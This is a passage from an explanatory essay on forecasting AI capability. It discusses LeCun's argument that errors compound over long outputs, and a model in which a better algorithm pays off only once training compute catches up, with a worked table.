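LeCun also argued that errors compound as a language model writes, just as they do over the steps of a long task. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have almost no chance of being right. Yet reasoning models often write that much and score higher when they do. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake, and these models can notice one and go back. Reasoning training made this behaviour much more common without replacing text prediction with a different architecture.

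LeCun's general claim is still open, and it is hard to test because it has no date and no agreed definition of human-level intelligence. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence that a language model can learn how an environment responds to its actions, but METR found much shorter time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision. Weak vision could come from a missing world model or from too little training on such tasks. The best evidence for LeCun's view would be a system of the kind he proposes that clearly beat language models on physical tasks with similar compute.

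Both of his failed predictions treated a weakness of existing models as a permanent limit of the method. Developers then got around it with more training or a different kind of training. A forecast that progress will stall needs evidence that neither approach will work, not just a list of things current models do badly.

### A better algorithm that has to wait for compute

Even if someone finds a missing component, capability may not jump straight away. Researchers often assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. If so, an algorithm that is 100 times better helps as much as 100 times more compute, and it does so immediately. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

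capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. A better algorithm helps only while there is enough compute to use it. The table uses arbitrary units and assumes that a discovery raises A from 10 to 1,000.

| Situation | A | T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| After the discovery | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
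| Compute grows tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute grows another tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the second rule, the discovery has no effect at first. Each later tenfold increase in compute then raises capability 100-fold, instead of the tenfold it would have without the discovery. Anyone who looked only at the most recent change would credit the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 100-fold increase in compute would take about three years.

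Real algorithms are less extreme than this, but the transformer was somewhat similar, since its advantage grew with compute. Someone who judged it only by small models in 2017 would have badly underestimated it.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to think that some future discoveries may not have to wait for more compute. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute kept growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do. The same incentive would apply to an AI system told to improve itself with a fixed number of chips.

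Whether a missing component would cause a sudden jump therefore depends partly on how much computing it needs. The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects would need only a consumer graphics card. That hardware is already widespread, so capability could rise as soon as someone found the algorithm. If continual learning instead required a separate, constantly updated copy of a large model for every user, the first working version might be too expensive for most users, and its benefits would spread only as the cost fell.
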